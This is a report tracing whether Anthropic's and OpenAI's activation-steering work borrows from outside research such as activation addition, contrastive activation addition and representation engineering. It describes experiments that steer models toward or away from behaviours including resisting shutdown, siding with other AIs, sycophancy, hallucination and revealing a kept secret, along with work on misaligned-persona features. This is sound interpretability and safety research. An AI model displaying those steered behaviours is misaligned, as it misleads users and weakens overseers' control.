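# What Anthropic's and OpenAI's steering work owes to outside research: Golden Gate Claude, persona vectors and misaligned-persona features

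## What steering is, and how a debt between research groups can be shown

Steering changes what a language model writes by adding a chosen pattern of numbers to its internal state as it processes each piece of text. Someone who wants a more cheerful chatbot can steer it instead of asking for cheerfulness in the prompt or retraining the model on cheerful text. In 2023, researchers mostly outside the large AI companies published three steering methods: activation addition, contrastive activation addition and representation engineering. In 2024, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, presented Golden Gate Claude, a chatbot steered into an obsession with the San Francisco bridge. In 2025, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, described internal features that control "misaligned personas", and Anthropic published "persona vectors" for traits such as flattery.

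Did Anthropic and OpenAI take steering from outside researchers, or did they develop it on their own? The answer affects who should get credit, and it helps show whether ideas from small groups, which cannot examine the insides of the largest commercial models, get used by the companies that train them. Answering the question requires some knowledge of how steering works and an agreed way to show that one group owes something to another.

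### Activations and directions

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. Most current models are transformers, which are networks made of stacked layers. For every token, the model keeps a long list of numbers that researchers call the residual stream. Each layer reads this list, computes an update and adds the update to it. Researchers call the numbers that a network computes while processing text its activations.

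The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the stream after layer $\ell$ as $h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell$. The two added terms come from the layer's attention, which moves information between tokens, and its multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information held at a single token. The stream is therefore a running total. Steering relies on this, because anything a researcher adds at one layer becomes part of the total that all later layers read.

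A list of numbers can also stand for a position in a space with one dimension per number. Steering rests on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that concepts correspond to directions in such a space. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues, 2025) takes its early evidence from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that older language software used to represent words. For example, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" came out as "queen". If a concept has a direction, adding that direction to the activations should make the concept weigh more in what the model writes, and measuring how far the activations already lie along it should show how strongly the concept is present. Both surveys distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, in which every concept has a direction, from a weak version, in which only some do, and both find much better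 evidence for the weak one.

If $x$ is the activation at some layer and $d$ is the direction, the steered activation is $x + \alpha d$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes a widely used way of finding $d$, the difference in means, which subtracts the average activation over text that does not show the behaviour from the average over text that does. Suppose the residual stream held three numbers per token, instead of the thousands in real models, with an average of (2, 0, 1) over flattering replies and (1, 0, 3) over frank ones. The steering vector for flattery is then (1, 0, −2). Adding twice this vector to an activation of (1, 1, 2) gives (3, 1, −2), which the later layers then process. Subtracting the vector pushes the model towards frankness.

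Steering does not change the model's weights, the parameters fixed by training. Its strength has to be chosen carefully, because large multipliers reduced the quality of the text when Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) tested them in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) lists several later reports that steering is fragile and depends heavily on the chosen strength. A direction that works is also not necessarily the only one. Barez and colleagues point out that finding a direction which turns a model's refusals on or off does not show that it captures everything the model uses to represent refusal. Two groups could steer the same behaviour with different vectors, so comparing their work requires looking at the methods they used.

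### Sparse autoencoders

Difference in means requires researchers to choose a concept beforehand and collect examples of it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns directions without being given a list of concepts. SAEs are meant to address a problem called superposition. Models appear to encode many more concepts than their activations have dimensions, so the directions overlap and a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. An SAE is a second network that approximates each activation as a sum of a few entries from a very large dictionary. Each entry is a feature (OpenAI calls it a latent) with its own direction in activation space, called its decoder vector. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the Anthropic paper behind Golden Gate Claude, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) built dictionaries of up to 34 million features for Claude 3 Sonnet. On an average token, fewer than 300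 features were active, and the approximation accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Researchers work out afterwards what a feature stands for, mainly by reading the texts on which it is most active.

Researchers can steer with an SAE feature in two ways. They can add a multiple of its decoder vector to the activations, as in $x + \alpha d$, or they can clamp the feature, which means fixing its activity at a chosen value while the model runs. Steering with an SAE therefore combines a dictionary, which supplies the direction, with a method of intervention, and a lab may have got the two from different places.

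### What citations can show

Scientists acknowledge debts by citing, and it matters where a citation appears. *SemanticCite* (2025), which describes software for checking citations, separates background citations, which supply context, from method citations, which point to a technique that the researchers used or adapted. In this report, a methods citation is one that appears where the researchers explain how they did something. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, OpenAI's paper on misaligned personas, cite the activation-addition paper, along with an earlier one from Anthropic, in the sentence that explains how they steer. Templeton and colleagues discuss the steering work of 2023 in their survey of related work, as a family of techniques that differs from their own. A methods citation is stronger evidence of a debt than a background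 citation, and either is stronger than no citation.

None of them is proof. Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues (2020), in *Status drives how we cite*, asked 9,380 researchers across many fields how much particular references had influenced their own papers. Of the 17,154 references they rated, 54% had little or no influence. Researchers also cite to set a scene, to persuade readers or to satisfy a reviewer. The estimated chance that a reference had a major influence was only about 16% even for a work with a thousand citations, compared with 6% for a work with one. The ratings are researchers' recollections of papers from 2015, and few of them can have worked on language models, but there is no obvious reason why citations of work that had little influence on a paper should be rarer in AI. Pressure from reviewers probably matters less for papers that a company publishes on its own website.

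General phrases of thanks are weaker evidence still. In *PST-Bench*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2024) had computer science graduate students mark the true sources of 1,576 papers in the field. Picking out references near phrases such as "inspired by" was among the worst automatic methods they tried for finding those sources. Anthropic's announcement *Persona vectors* (2025) includes the phrase "building on prior research in the field", which acknowledges a debt without identifying whom it is owed to.

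A missing citation is also ambiguous, because an idea heard in conversation can shape a project without being cited. Teplitskiy and colleagues found that researchers were more likely to have discovered references through colleagues and talks if they found them early in a project than if they added them later. The early references were also more influential.

### What a comparison of methods can show

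Methods can be compared whether or not the papers cite each other. For each case, this report compares how the researchers found the direction, how they injected it and what they used it for. A direction may come from two contrasting prompts, from an average over hundreds of examples, or from an SAE. To inject it, researchers choose a layer, whether to steer some or all tokens, and whether to add a vector or clamp a feature. Their purposes range from checking their interpretation of a feature to controlling a chatbot's character.

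Similarity on some of these points is stronger evidence of a debt than on others. Adding a vector to the residual stream is so simple that several groups could easily have thought of it independently. An unusual shared detail, such as the same odd way of building contrasting examples, would be much less likely to be a coincidence.

Even closely similar methods may both derive from the same earlier work. Panickssery and colleagues note that two other 2023 papers, one on making models truthful and one on representation engineering, used the same mean-difference step as they did. Templeton and colleagues trace steering back further, to researchers who did vector arithmetic inside generative adversarial networks and variational autoencoders, two older kinds of generative model. If a lab and an outside group both drew on that older work, their similarity is not evidence that one borrowed from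 the other. Zhang and colleagues count a reference as a source only if it directly inspired the main idea or supplied the basic method, and they exclude a source's own sources. By this rule, a lab that builds on contrastive activation addition has a direct debt to the contrastive activation addition paper, and only an indirect one to the work that paper built on.

### Authorship, and what "outside" means

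A paper's author list shows who did the work, and the affiliations show who employed them at the time. Sometimes this is clear, as with Wang and colleagues, who all list OpenAI. If a lab's paper has an outside author, or an outside paper has an author from a lab, an idea could have travelled between the groups through that person.

People change employers, though, and take what they know with them. Hoagy Cunningham was the lead author of an outside 2023 paper on SAEs and also co-wrote Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity*, which cites it. Monte MacDiarmid co-wrote both that Anthropic paper and the activation-addition paper. Their presence makes it very likely that the Anthropic team knew the outside work, but it doesn't show what the team would have done without it. Affiliations can also mislead. The paper by Panickssery and colleagues was first published in December 2023, and three of its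 six authors list Anthropic in the July 2024 version, but they may not have worked there while doing the research.

"Outside" work here means work by people who were neither employed nor supervised by Anthropic or OpenAI. University groups, non-profit organisations and independent researchers usually qualify. Contrastive activation addition is a borderline case because its author list is mixed, which is not unusual. *Big Tech influence over AI research revisited* (2023), a study of how the spread of ideas varies with their authors' employers, treats mixed teams separately from purely academic or company ones, and its findings are evidence against a simple two-way split.

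Two training programmes blur the line further. MATS is an independent research programme that places newcomers to AI safety with experienced mentors for 10 to 12 weeks, with a possible extension of 6 to 12 months. Its call for applications, *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*, lists 446 fellows over four years and mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and many other organisations. According to MATS, in the group of projects that Anthropic's researchers supervise, the mentor who pitches a project becomes its primary mentor and the main decision-maker on its milestones. The fellow is usually first or joint first author. Many fellows later take jobs at organisations such as Anthropic, OpenAI or the non-profit Redwood Research.

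The Anthropic Fellows programme is the company's own version, and its first cohort began in March 2025. Anthropic said at the launch that it would fund fellows and match them with its researchers, but that they would not officially be its employees. Fellows now work for four months. They choose among ideas pitched by mentors and shape the project. Anthropic says more than 200 people have taken part and over 35% of past fellows joined the company full-time.

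A fellow's paper would count as outside work if employment were the only test. But an Anthropic mentor may have suggested the idea, and the company certainly provided the money and computing power. A fellow may also bring a method learned or invented elsewhere. Persona vectors came from the Fellows programme, and Anthropic carried out a later study of chatbot personas through both programmes. Such papers are better judged by who proposed the project and whose method it used. Where the public record does not settle that, the judgment has to rest on the citations and the methods.

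### Three verdicts

A lab has *adopted* outside work when it uses an outside method with at most minor changes, and either citations or an unmistakable likeness in the details link the two. It has *adapted* outside work when it keeps a recognisable part, such as how a direction is found or injected, and changes or replaces the rest. It has *developed* a method *in parallel* when the method grew out of its own earlier research and it cites outside papers, if at all, as context or comparison.

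Two groups often make the same discovery independently. The sociologist Robert Merton argued that simultaneous discovery is common in science, and *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) supports this with physics papers. Of 80 that the researchers examined by hand, 64 were simultaneous discoveries, and in 34 of those the authors mentioned an independent counterpart. So a lab can cite outside work and still have found the method independently. But a verdict of independence needs positive evidence, above all an earlier paper from the same lab that already leads towards the method. If a lab neither cites the outside work nor has such a history, the origin is unknown.

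A paper can also be partly borrowed and partly original. For example, a lab might find its directions with an SAE it developed itself and inject them with another group's vector addition method.

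## Activation addition and the older work behind it

Researchers were adding vectors to the internal states of neural networks years before 2023, and Anthropic, OpenAI and the outside groups could all read their papers. Activation addition, the first of the three outside methods of 2023, has many such forerunners.

### Word vectors and smile vectors

In 2013, Tomas Mikolov and colleagues trained simple networks to predict words from their context. They found that they could get from "king" to "queen" by adding and subtracting the lists of numbers the networks stored for each word. Subtraction also gave other directions, such as one from a country to its capital. They worked only with these stored numbers and did not change what a network did while it ran.

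People who built image generators came closer to steering. Their generators turned a list of numbers, called a latent vector, into a picture. Anders Larsen and colleagues found that adding a direction for a visual attribute to the latent vector produced a picture with that attribute. In 2016 Tom White computed a "smile vector" by subtracting the average latent vector for pictures without a smile from the average for pictures of smiling faces. Adding the smile vector made a face smile, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. Contrastive activation addition applied the same calculation, called the difference in means, to a chatbot in 2023.

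White also found that a smile vector made from the raw averages made faces less masculine, because women in the photo collection smiled much more often than men. White had to balance the examples by gender to avoid this. Later steering work, which uses sentences instead of faces, has the same problem, because any accidental difference between the two sets of examples ends up in the vector.

In *Activation Addition* (2023), Turner, Thiergart and colleagues cite Larsen and White as forerunners. Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic point to the same line of work.

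Another early project anticipated the combination of steering with sparse autoencoders. In 2017 Gabriel Goh, who later worked at OpenAI, automatically extracted meaningful directions from the latent spaces of image and language models. He used ideas from sparse coding, which rebuilds a signal from a few entries in a dictionary. One direction controlled whether a generated sentence described one aeroplane or a group of them.

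### Steering text before 2023

In 2017, Alec Radford, Rafal Jozefowicz and Ilya Sutskever at OpenAI trained a network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. One of the network's 4,096 units tracked whether a review was favourable. When the researchers held that unit at a positive or negative value, the network wrote favourable or unfavourable reviews. This is clamping, applied to a single unit instead of an SAE feature. So OpenAI knew before the outside papers of 2023 that fixing one internal value can change the tone of a text. But the researchers found their "sentiment neuron" without looking for it, and they had no method for finding a unit for another trait they chose.

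The Plug and Play Language Model, which Sumanth Dathathri and colleagues published in 2020, was a method for steering a language model's writing toward a chosen attribute, such as a positive tone. For each attribute, they trained a small classifier that read the model's activations. As the model wrote, their program calculated which changes to the activations would make the classifier more confident that the attribute was present, and applied them before the model continued. Given an opening about a dead dog, the steered model wrote that the dog had been a legend in its home state of Virginia. The method's drawbacks were that every attribute needed its own classifier and that steering took extra computation throughout the writing.

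In 2022 Nishant Subramani, Nivedita Suresh and Matthew Peters steered a model without a classifier. They kept the weights of a small GPT-2 model fixed and started from a random vector. Using gradient descent, the method used to train networks, they adjusted the vector step by step until adding it to the activations made the model produce a chosen sentence almost word for word. They called vectors found this way "steering vectors", and arithmetic on them could turn a negative sentence into a positive one. In 2023 Evan Hernandez, Belinda Li and Jacob Andreas used learned vectors in a similar way to edit what a larger model, GPT-J, treated as facts.

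By early 2023, several groups had changed a language model's output by adding vectors to its activations. All of them had to train something to get the vector, and Subramani's group had to repeat the optimisation for every sentence.

### From a maze to GPT-2

Activation addition, which takes less computation, grew out of work by Alexander Turner, Peli Grietzer and Lisa Thiergart on a small network that had learned to guide a mouse to cheese in a maze. They recorded the network's activations on the same maze with and without the cheese, then subtracted the second set from the first. When they subtracted this "cheese vector" while the network ran, the mouse behaved more or less as if the cheese were absent. Adding it did very little. A second vector, made from mazes with and without a path extending to the top-right corner, drew the mouse towards that corner.

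Neither vector involved any optimisation. Turner's team then tried the same subtraction on GPT-2-XL, a 48-layer language model with 1.5 billion parameters that OpenAI released openly in 2019. Their procedure, activation addition (ActAdd), has four steps.

1. Choose a prompt $p_+$ that expresses the wanted property and a prompt $p_-$ that expresses its opposite, such as "Love" and "Hate". Pad the shorter one until both have the same number of tokens.
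2. Run the model on each prompt and record the residual stream as it enters a chosen layer $\ell$.
3. Subtract the second recording from the first.
4. Run the model on the user's prompt $p^*$ as far as layer $\ell$, add the difference multiplied by a coefficient $c$, and let the remaining layers finish.

In symbols, where $h^\ell(p)$ is the residual stream entering layer $\ell$ for prompt $p$:

$$h^\ell_{\text{steered}} = h^\ell(p^*) + c\,\big[h^\ell(p_+) - h^\ell(p_-)\big]$$

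Because the recordings cover whole prompts, the difference contains a separate vector for each token position. Turner's team usually lined these up with the start of the user's prompt. A "Love" minus "Hate" vector therefore directly changes the activations of only the first few tokens, and attention carries the effect to later ones.

Turner and colleagues explain the arithmetic with an imaginary model whose residual stream holds one number per token. For the user's prompt, "I love dogs", the stream before layer 6 holds −10 at the marker that opens every text, 20 at "I", 35 at "love" and 5 at "dogs". For the prompt "wedding", it holds −10 at the marker and 36 at "wedding". Suppose a blank prompt of the same length gives −10 and 6, and the coefficient is 2.

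| | Opening marker | "I" | "love" | "dogs" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's prompt | −10 | 20 | 35 | 5 |
| "wedding" minus blank | 0 | 30 | – | – |
| Multiplied by 2 | 0 | 60 | – | – |
| Steered stream | −10 | 80 | 35 | 5 |

The marker's value does not change. The model reads from left to right, so the model's activations at the first position cannot depend on what follows, and the subtraction cancels them. The subtraction also removes much of what the model would compute for any prompt, leaving what is particular to weddings. The subtraction matters in practice, because when Turner's team added the activations for "Love" without subtracting anything, GPT-2-XL completed "I hate you because" with insults.

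The two prompts can share a subject. Subtracting "I do not talk about weddings constantly" from "I talk about weddings constantly" produced a vector that steered the model towards weddings, even though the word appears in both prompts. Turner and colleagues conclude that the method works above the level of single words. They also inserted the raw word vectors for "Anger" and "Calm", which no layer had processed, at layer 20. The completions became barely angrier, while the normal layer-20 vector produced furious ones, so most of the effect must come from what the first 20 layers compute about the words.

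### Inference-time intervention

Kenneth Li and colleagues at Harvard published a similar method, inference-time intervention, in June 2023, a few weeks after Turner's team first posted its GPT-2 results online. They wanted to make a model more truthful. Using TruthfulQA, a collection of questions with true and false answers, they trained a simple classifier on each attention head (one of the parallel units that make up a layer's attention) to find the heads that behaved differently for true and false statements. They then shifted those heads' activations in the truthful direction each time the model produced a token.

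Inference-time intervention requires dozens to hundreds of labelled statements and some training, while activation addition can work from a single pair of prompts. Inference-time intervention also acts on selected heads at every new token, while activation addition acts once, on the residual stream of the prompt. Turner and colleagues describe Li's method as an independent development, and the dates support them, since a few weeks is very little time to plan, run and write up such a study. Two unconnected groups therefore developed computed steering vectors at almost the same time, and a lab that added a vector to a model in 2024 could also have come up with the idea independently.

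### What the wedding vector did

In the paper's best-known example, steering with "Love" minus "Hate" leads the model to complete "I hate you because" with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". The team picked this completion from 30 samples, so it is among the least informative examples, and the wedding experiments are a better test.

In the simplest experiment, GPT-2-XL had to continue the sentence "I went up to my friend and said". The steering vector was the model's activations for "weddings" minus those for a blank prompt, with a coefficient of 1. The team injected it before each of the 48 layers in turn and generated 200 40-token continuations for each layer. Injection before layer 6 worked best. More than 90% of those continuations contained at least one of nine wedding-related words, such as "bride" or "honeymoon", compared with about 2% without steering. The effect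 weakened steadily at later layers. Counting words doesn't measure whether a continuation makes sense, and the experiment covered only one topic and one prompt.

A second experiment tested whether steering damaged the model's other abilities. The team took 300,000 web documents, half of which contained a wedding word, and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. Steering improved predictions for wedding-related documents, and the improvement grew with the share of wedding words. Predictions for other documents hardly changed. On 29,774 general-knowledge sentences from the ConceptNet collection, the steered model filled in the missing word about as well as the original.

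Turner and colleagues then compared steering with putting the word "weddings" in front of the text. They report the ratio of the changed perplexity to the original, so a ratio below 1 is an improvement. On wedding-related text, steering gave 0.875 and the added word 0.890. On unrelated text, steering gave 0.994 and the added word 1.132. This is good evidence that a steering vector does something different from inserting an extra word, but it is poor evidence that steering beats prompting, because nobody would seriously use a single stray word as a prompt.

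The October 2024 version of the paper adds tests on newer models, including Meta's OPT. On OPT, the team used the "Love" minus "Hate" vector to make completions less toxic on a standard set of prompts that tend to provoke abusive text. The average toxicity score fell by about a sixth, from 0.134 to 0.112. This is a modest gain, much less dramatic than the wedding result.

### Weaknesses

Turner and colleagues acknowledge several limitations of activation addition. A user has to search for a good pair of prompts, layer and coefficient, which makes the method less convenient than writing a prompt. Coefficients between 3 and 15 were typical, but the team could not explain when a large one would harm the output. A coefficient of 100 on a wedding vector produced garbled sentences, while "Anger" minus "Calm" left the text readable even at 2,000. A vector meant to make the model follow the word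 "goose" with a scream produced nonsense. Steering with "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" minus "The Eiffel Tower is in France" made the model direct the tower's visitors to the Vatican, but slightly different wordings of the same pair worked much less well.

Using a single pair of prompts is probably part of the trouble. Like White's photographs, two short prompts differ in accidental ways as well as the intended one, and a single pair gives no way to average out the accidental differences. Turner's team searched for about an hour for a vector that would make GPT-2-XL write in French and found none. One reader of their online post then built one by adding up dozens of activation differences from sentences that began in English and ended in French. Another reader asked why the team had not averaged the difference over many pairs and added the result at every position of the new text. Panickssery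 and colleagues, including Turner, did nearly that in contrastive activation addition, which averages over many pairs of examples and adds the vector at every token after the user's prompt.

*AxBench* (2025) is more damaging to the case for steering as a practical tool. In this benchmark, which uses two versions of Google's open Gemma 2 model, prompting beat every existing steering method and fine-tuning came second. The result concerns steering methods in general. Activation addition is still scientifically interesting, because if adding a direction for love makes a model write lovingly, then the model uses something like that direction when it writes.

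Activation addition also needs access to a model's internal activations. Turner and colleagues point out that this stops customers from using it on commercial models. An open model such as GPT-2-XL was therefore the natural choice for an outside group developing the method, and only the companies that run the most widely used models could try it on them.

### Publication and authors

The team first presented its GPT-2 results in May 2023 on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for discussing AI safety, and the paper followed in August. The announcement, *ActAdd Steering Language Models Without Optimization*, describes the paper as a full write-up of the GPT-2 work with a few systematic tests added. Turner had the original idea and led the team. Monte MacDiarmid wrote code and ran many of the experiments, David Udell did much of the writing, Thiergart studied where in the prompt to add the vector,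 and Ulisse Mini provided infrastructure. Gavin Leech joined for the paper.

Readers of the forum disputed how new the work was. The team claimed to be the first to steer a language model with added activation vectors without using optimisation to find them. One critic replied that the project had adapted well-explored ideas to a new use, since subtracting averages is much like a single step of gradient descent and steering an image model is much like steering a language model. The critic is right that the component ideas already existed, as White's smile vector needed no optimisation either. But the team's claim covered only language models, so it seems fair. The novelty was that anyone could now type two prompts and get a steering vector for a language model within seconds.

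An early version of the paper, in the format of a 2024 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, lists no author at Anthropic or OpenAI. It places Turner at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, Leech at the University of Bristol and the research company Arb Research, and Thiergart and Mini at SERI MATS, the earlier name of the MATS training programme. It lists Udell and MacDiarmid as independent. By October 2024, the paper listed independent researchers and authors at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (a non-profit in Berkeley), Bristol, MATS and, in one case, Anthropic. MacDiarmid had by then co-written Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity*. The early affiliations place activation addition clearly outside both companies, although the later version alone could make it look like a partly Anthropic project.

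Researchers at both Anthropic and OpenAI knew of activation addition by May 2023, a year before Golden Gate Claude. The forum post thanks 19 people for feedback, including Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who later led that company's work on large sparse autoencoders. Tristan Hume of Anthropic had suggested telling a model to keep a secret, then testing whether a steering vector would make the model reveal it. Their feedback does not show that either company used the method.

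Outside researchers also drew on Anthropic's work. Turner and colleagues take their account of the residual stream from a 2021 paper by Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic, and their version of the linear representation hypothesis follows a 2022 paper from the same group.

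## Contrastive activation addition and representation engineering

In the second half of 2023, two projects replaced activation addition's single pair of prompts with many contrasting examples. Contrastive activation addition (CAA) involved Alexander Turner, who had led the work on activation addition, and several people with ties to Anthropic. Representation engineering (RepE) came from a larger group around the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit.

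### How CAA builds and adds a vector

Panickssery and colleagues start from multiple-choice questions with two options, one showing a behaviour and the other its opposite. One of their questions about refusal asks how to plagiarise an essay without detection. Option A advises rewording sentences, and option B declines to help. The researchers give the model the whole question twice, changing only whether A or B is filled in as the answer, and record the residual stream at that letter.

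The activations at a single answer letter probably contain much of what separates a flattering reply from a frank one. When the team let Llama 2 Chat, an open chatbot from Meta, continue writing after the letter, it justified whichever option it had apparently chosen. In one question, a Sikh user asked which of two statements about faith the assistant agreed with. After A, which matched the user's beliefs, the model wrote as though it were a Sikh itself and agreed completely. After B, it politely pointed out that other spiritual paths exist.

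The steering vector is the average of these differences over the whole set of questions:

$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(q,\,a_+,\,a_-)\in D}\big[h^\ell(q,a_+) - h^\ell(q,a_-)\big]$$

Here $D$ is the set of questions and $|D|$ is its size. For each question $q$, $a_+$ is the letter of the option that shows the behaviour, $a_-$ is the other letter, and $h^\ell$ is the residual stream at the letter in layer $\ell$. The sets held 290 to 1,000 questions per behaviour.

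An imaginary model with three numbers per token illustrates what the averaging removes. The first number records the letter (1 for A, −1 for B), the second records corrigibility (willingness to accept correction from humans), and the third records the topic.

| | Corrigible answer | Other answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 (corrigible answer is A) | (1, 3, 5) | (−1, 1, 5) | (2, 2, 0) |
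| Question 2 (corrigible answer is B) | (−1, 4, 2) | (1, 2, 2) | (−2, 2, 0) |
| Average | | | (0, 2, 0) |

Both answers in a pair respond to the same question, so subtracting one's activations from the other's removes the topic. The corrigible answer is A in one question and B in the other, so averaging the differences removes the letter and leaves only corrigibility. If the corrigible answer were always A, the vector would also push the model towards the letter A.

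To steer, the team adds $c\,v_\ell$ to the residual stream at layer $\ell$ for every token after the user's prompt, including each token the model writes. The multiplier $c$ is positive to strengthen the behaviour and negative to weaken it. Unlike activation addition, CAA uses the same vector at every position and keeps adding it as the model writes. Making a vector took about five minutes on a single rented GPU.

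### What CAA did to Llama 2

The team tested seven behaviours on the 7-billion-parameter and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 Chat. They measured the average probability that the model gave to the answer showing the behaviour, using 50 held-out questions for each. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the average for corrigibility was 0.57 without steering, 0.45 with a multiplier of −1 and 0.83 with a multiplier of +1. The average for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, hardly changed.

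The smaller model's results were similarly uneven. The table also includes copies of the model that the team fine-tuned (trained further) on the same questions.

| Behaviour (7-billion-parameter model) | Vector subtracted | Unsteered | Vector added | Fine-tuned against | Fine-tuned towards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siding with other AIs | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.12 | 0.80 |
| Corrigibility | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.91 | 0.19 | 0.93 |
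| Hallucination (inventing facts) | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.32 | 1.00 |
| Preferring quick rewards | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| "Survival instinct" | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.82 |
| Sycophancy | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.48 |
| Refusal | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Adding the vector raised the probability for five of the seven behaviours. Sycophancy fell whether the team added or subtracted the sycophancy vector. Fine-tuning the model towards sycophancy also made it choose sycophantic answers less often, so the questions may be a poor test of sycophancy. The "survival instinct" label is confusing because the team's system prompts, scoring instructions and sample answers all treat willingness to accept shutdown as the positive direction.

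The team also let the steered models write freely, since answering with a letter is a narrow skill. One question falsely assumed that Mexicans traditionally make tacos from the pages of old books, and asked what they put in them. The smaller model listed fillings for "book tacos" when the researchers added the hallucination vector, and replied that tacos use corn or flour tortillas when they subtracted it. The researchers had computed the vector from single-letter answers, yet it changed whole paragraphs, which is good evidence that it captures more than a habit of answering tests.

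Steering only slightly reduced the models' general ability. In the first version of the paper, from December 2023, the team tested this on 285 questions from MMLU, a broad exam for language models. The unsteered 7-billion-parameter model gave the right answer an average probability of about 0.5. Ten of the twelve steered runs came within 0.02 of their unsteered counterparts. The worst case was subtracting the corrigibility vector, which lowered the figure from 0.50 to 0.44. In the larger model, one vector lowered it from 0.49 to 0.43.

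### Prompting and fine-tuning as rivals

Anyone who can steer a model can also prompt or fine-tune it, so CAA is only useful if it adds to what those methods can do. In the team's January 2024 forum announcement, Turner claimed that it does. The evidence came from free-text answers that Claude 2, an Anthropic model, rated for sycophancy. The unsteered 7-billion-parameter model was sycophantic in 8% of its answers. Fine-tuning it towards sycophancy raised this to 12.5%, adding the vector instead raised it to 22%, and doing both raised it to 32.5%.

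The experiment settled little about reducing sycophancy, which is what a developer would want. Fine-tuning alone brought the rate down to 2% and steering alone to 1%, which left too little room to tell whether the two together did better. Turner accepted that the team needed harder questions. Critics also objected that the team had trained the model to pick answer letters and then judged its free writing, while a developer would normally train on free writing from the start. In the table, fine-tuning was at least as strong as steering on most of the multiple-choice tests, and much stronger for refusal and quick rewards.

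The first comparison with prompting was also weak. The team put examples of sycophantic or frank answers before the question. Sycophantic examples raised sycophancy more than steering did, but frank examples did not lower it as much as steering did. In the comments on *Steering Llama 2 with contrastive activation additions*, the January announcement, one of the researchers conceded that they had not chosen the examples to be persuasive and said they should also have varied the system prompt, the instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation.

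The published paper includes system prompts. For sycophancy, one prompt told the model that it was agreeable and made others feel good, and the other told it to think for itself and be truthful. Panickssery and colleagues conclude that adding CAA to such prompts changes behaviour further. The prompts are only a sentence or two long, though, so the result does not show that steering would beat a carefully written prompt.

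CAA can also make models less accurate. *Playing Devil's Advocate*, a 2026 study of steering with character vectors, describes CAA as the standard mitigation for sycophancy but reports that it lowers accuracy when the user is right. In an early experiment on Llama 2 Chat, from August 2023, subtracting the sycophancy vector occasionally produced factual errors because the model became more disagreeable in general. Subtracting the vector seems to remove some warranted agreement too.

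### Where CAA began

Nina Rimsky and Nina Panickssery are the same person, so citations of "Rimsky et al." and "Panickssery et al." for CAA refer to the same paper. Her name appears as Rimsky in the August 2024 conference version and as Panickssery in the current online preprint.

*Reducing sycophancy and improving honesty via activation steering* (Rimsky, 2023) described nearly the whole method in July 2023, well before the paper. Rimsky took 5,000 questions from an Anthropic dataset in which a user states an opinion and then asks for the model's view. She recorded the residual stream of the base Llama 2 model after a sycophantic and after a non-sycophantic answer letter, and averaged the differences to get a steering vector. Adding the vector made the model do worse on TruthfulQA, and subtracting it made the model do better. With the vector added, the model wrote that a penny dropped from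 the Empire State Building would kill you. With it subtracted, the model wrote that you would be fine. Her follow-up in August, *Modulating sycophancy in an RLHF model via activation steering*, repeated the experiment on the chat version of Llama 2, which Meta had already trained on human feedback. In that experiment, subtracting the vector occasionally caused factual errors.

Both posts name MATS, the training programme, as the setting and Evan Hubinger as the mentor. The second also thanks Turner for feedback and ideas. Turner's list of contributions to the later paper gives more detail:

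- Rimsky had the idea of using a dataset of contrasting pairs, wrote the original code and ran most of the experiments.
- Hubinger supervised her and contributed direction and ideas for the first experiments.
- Turner supervised two other MATS participants, Nick Gabrieli and Julian Schulz, and organised the writing.
- Meg Tong ran experiments that influenced the paper.

CAA's central idea came from Nina Panickssery before she worked at Anthropic. The July 2024 version of the paper lists her, Tong and Hubinger at Anthropic, but according to *Nina Panickssery*, MATS's profile of her, she joined the company after the MATS programme.

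Anthropic still influenced the project. The questions for five of the seven behaviours came from a dataset that Ethan Perez and colleagues at the company had published in 2022, and the team wrote its own questions only for hallucination and refusal. Hubinger, Rimsky's supervisor, was one of Perez's co-authors, so he had worked with the company before her project began. CAA is best described as a trainee's project in an independent programme, built on an outside method, with Anthropic's data and a mentor close to Anthropic. An Anthropic paper that cites CAA is citing work that some Anthropic staff wrote at least partly before they joined the company.

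The same overlap gave Anthropic easy access to the method. A reader commenting on Rimsky's August post asked whether Anthropic could compute a sycophancy vector for Claude and subtract it. Turner was helping to set up a new alignment team at Google DeepMind, and he wrote in January 2024 that his first project there would be to try the technique on DeepMind's large internal models.

Other researchers were also averaging over pairs. Turner credits both Kenneth Li's team and the team that developed a method called in-context vectors with independently deriving nearly the same technique as activation addition in 2023. He also praises the vectors in the RepE paper, which came out two months before the CAA paper.

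### Representation engineering: reading a concept

In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) wanted a general way to find out which concepts a model is representing (reading) and then to change them (control).

Their basic method for reading is linear artificial tomography, or LAT, a name borrowed from brain scanning. It has three steps.

1. **Stimulus.** The researchers write texts that vary in the concept and put them into a template that makes the model attend to it. A typical template tells the model to consider the amount of some concept in a passage and ends with "The amount of <concept> is". To study a process such as lying, they instead give the model paired instructions, one to be honest and one to be dishonest.
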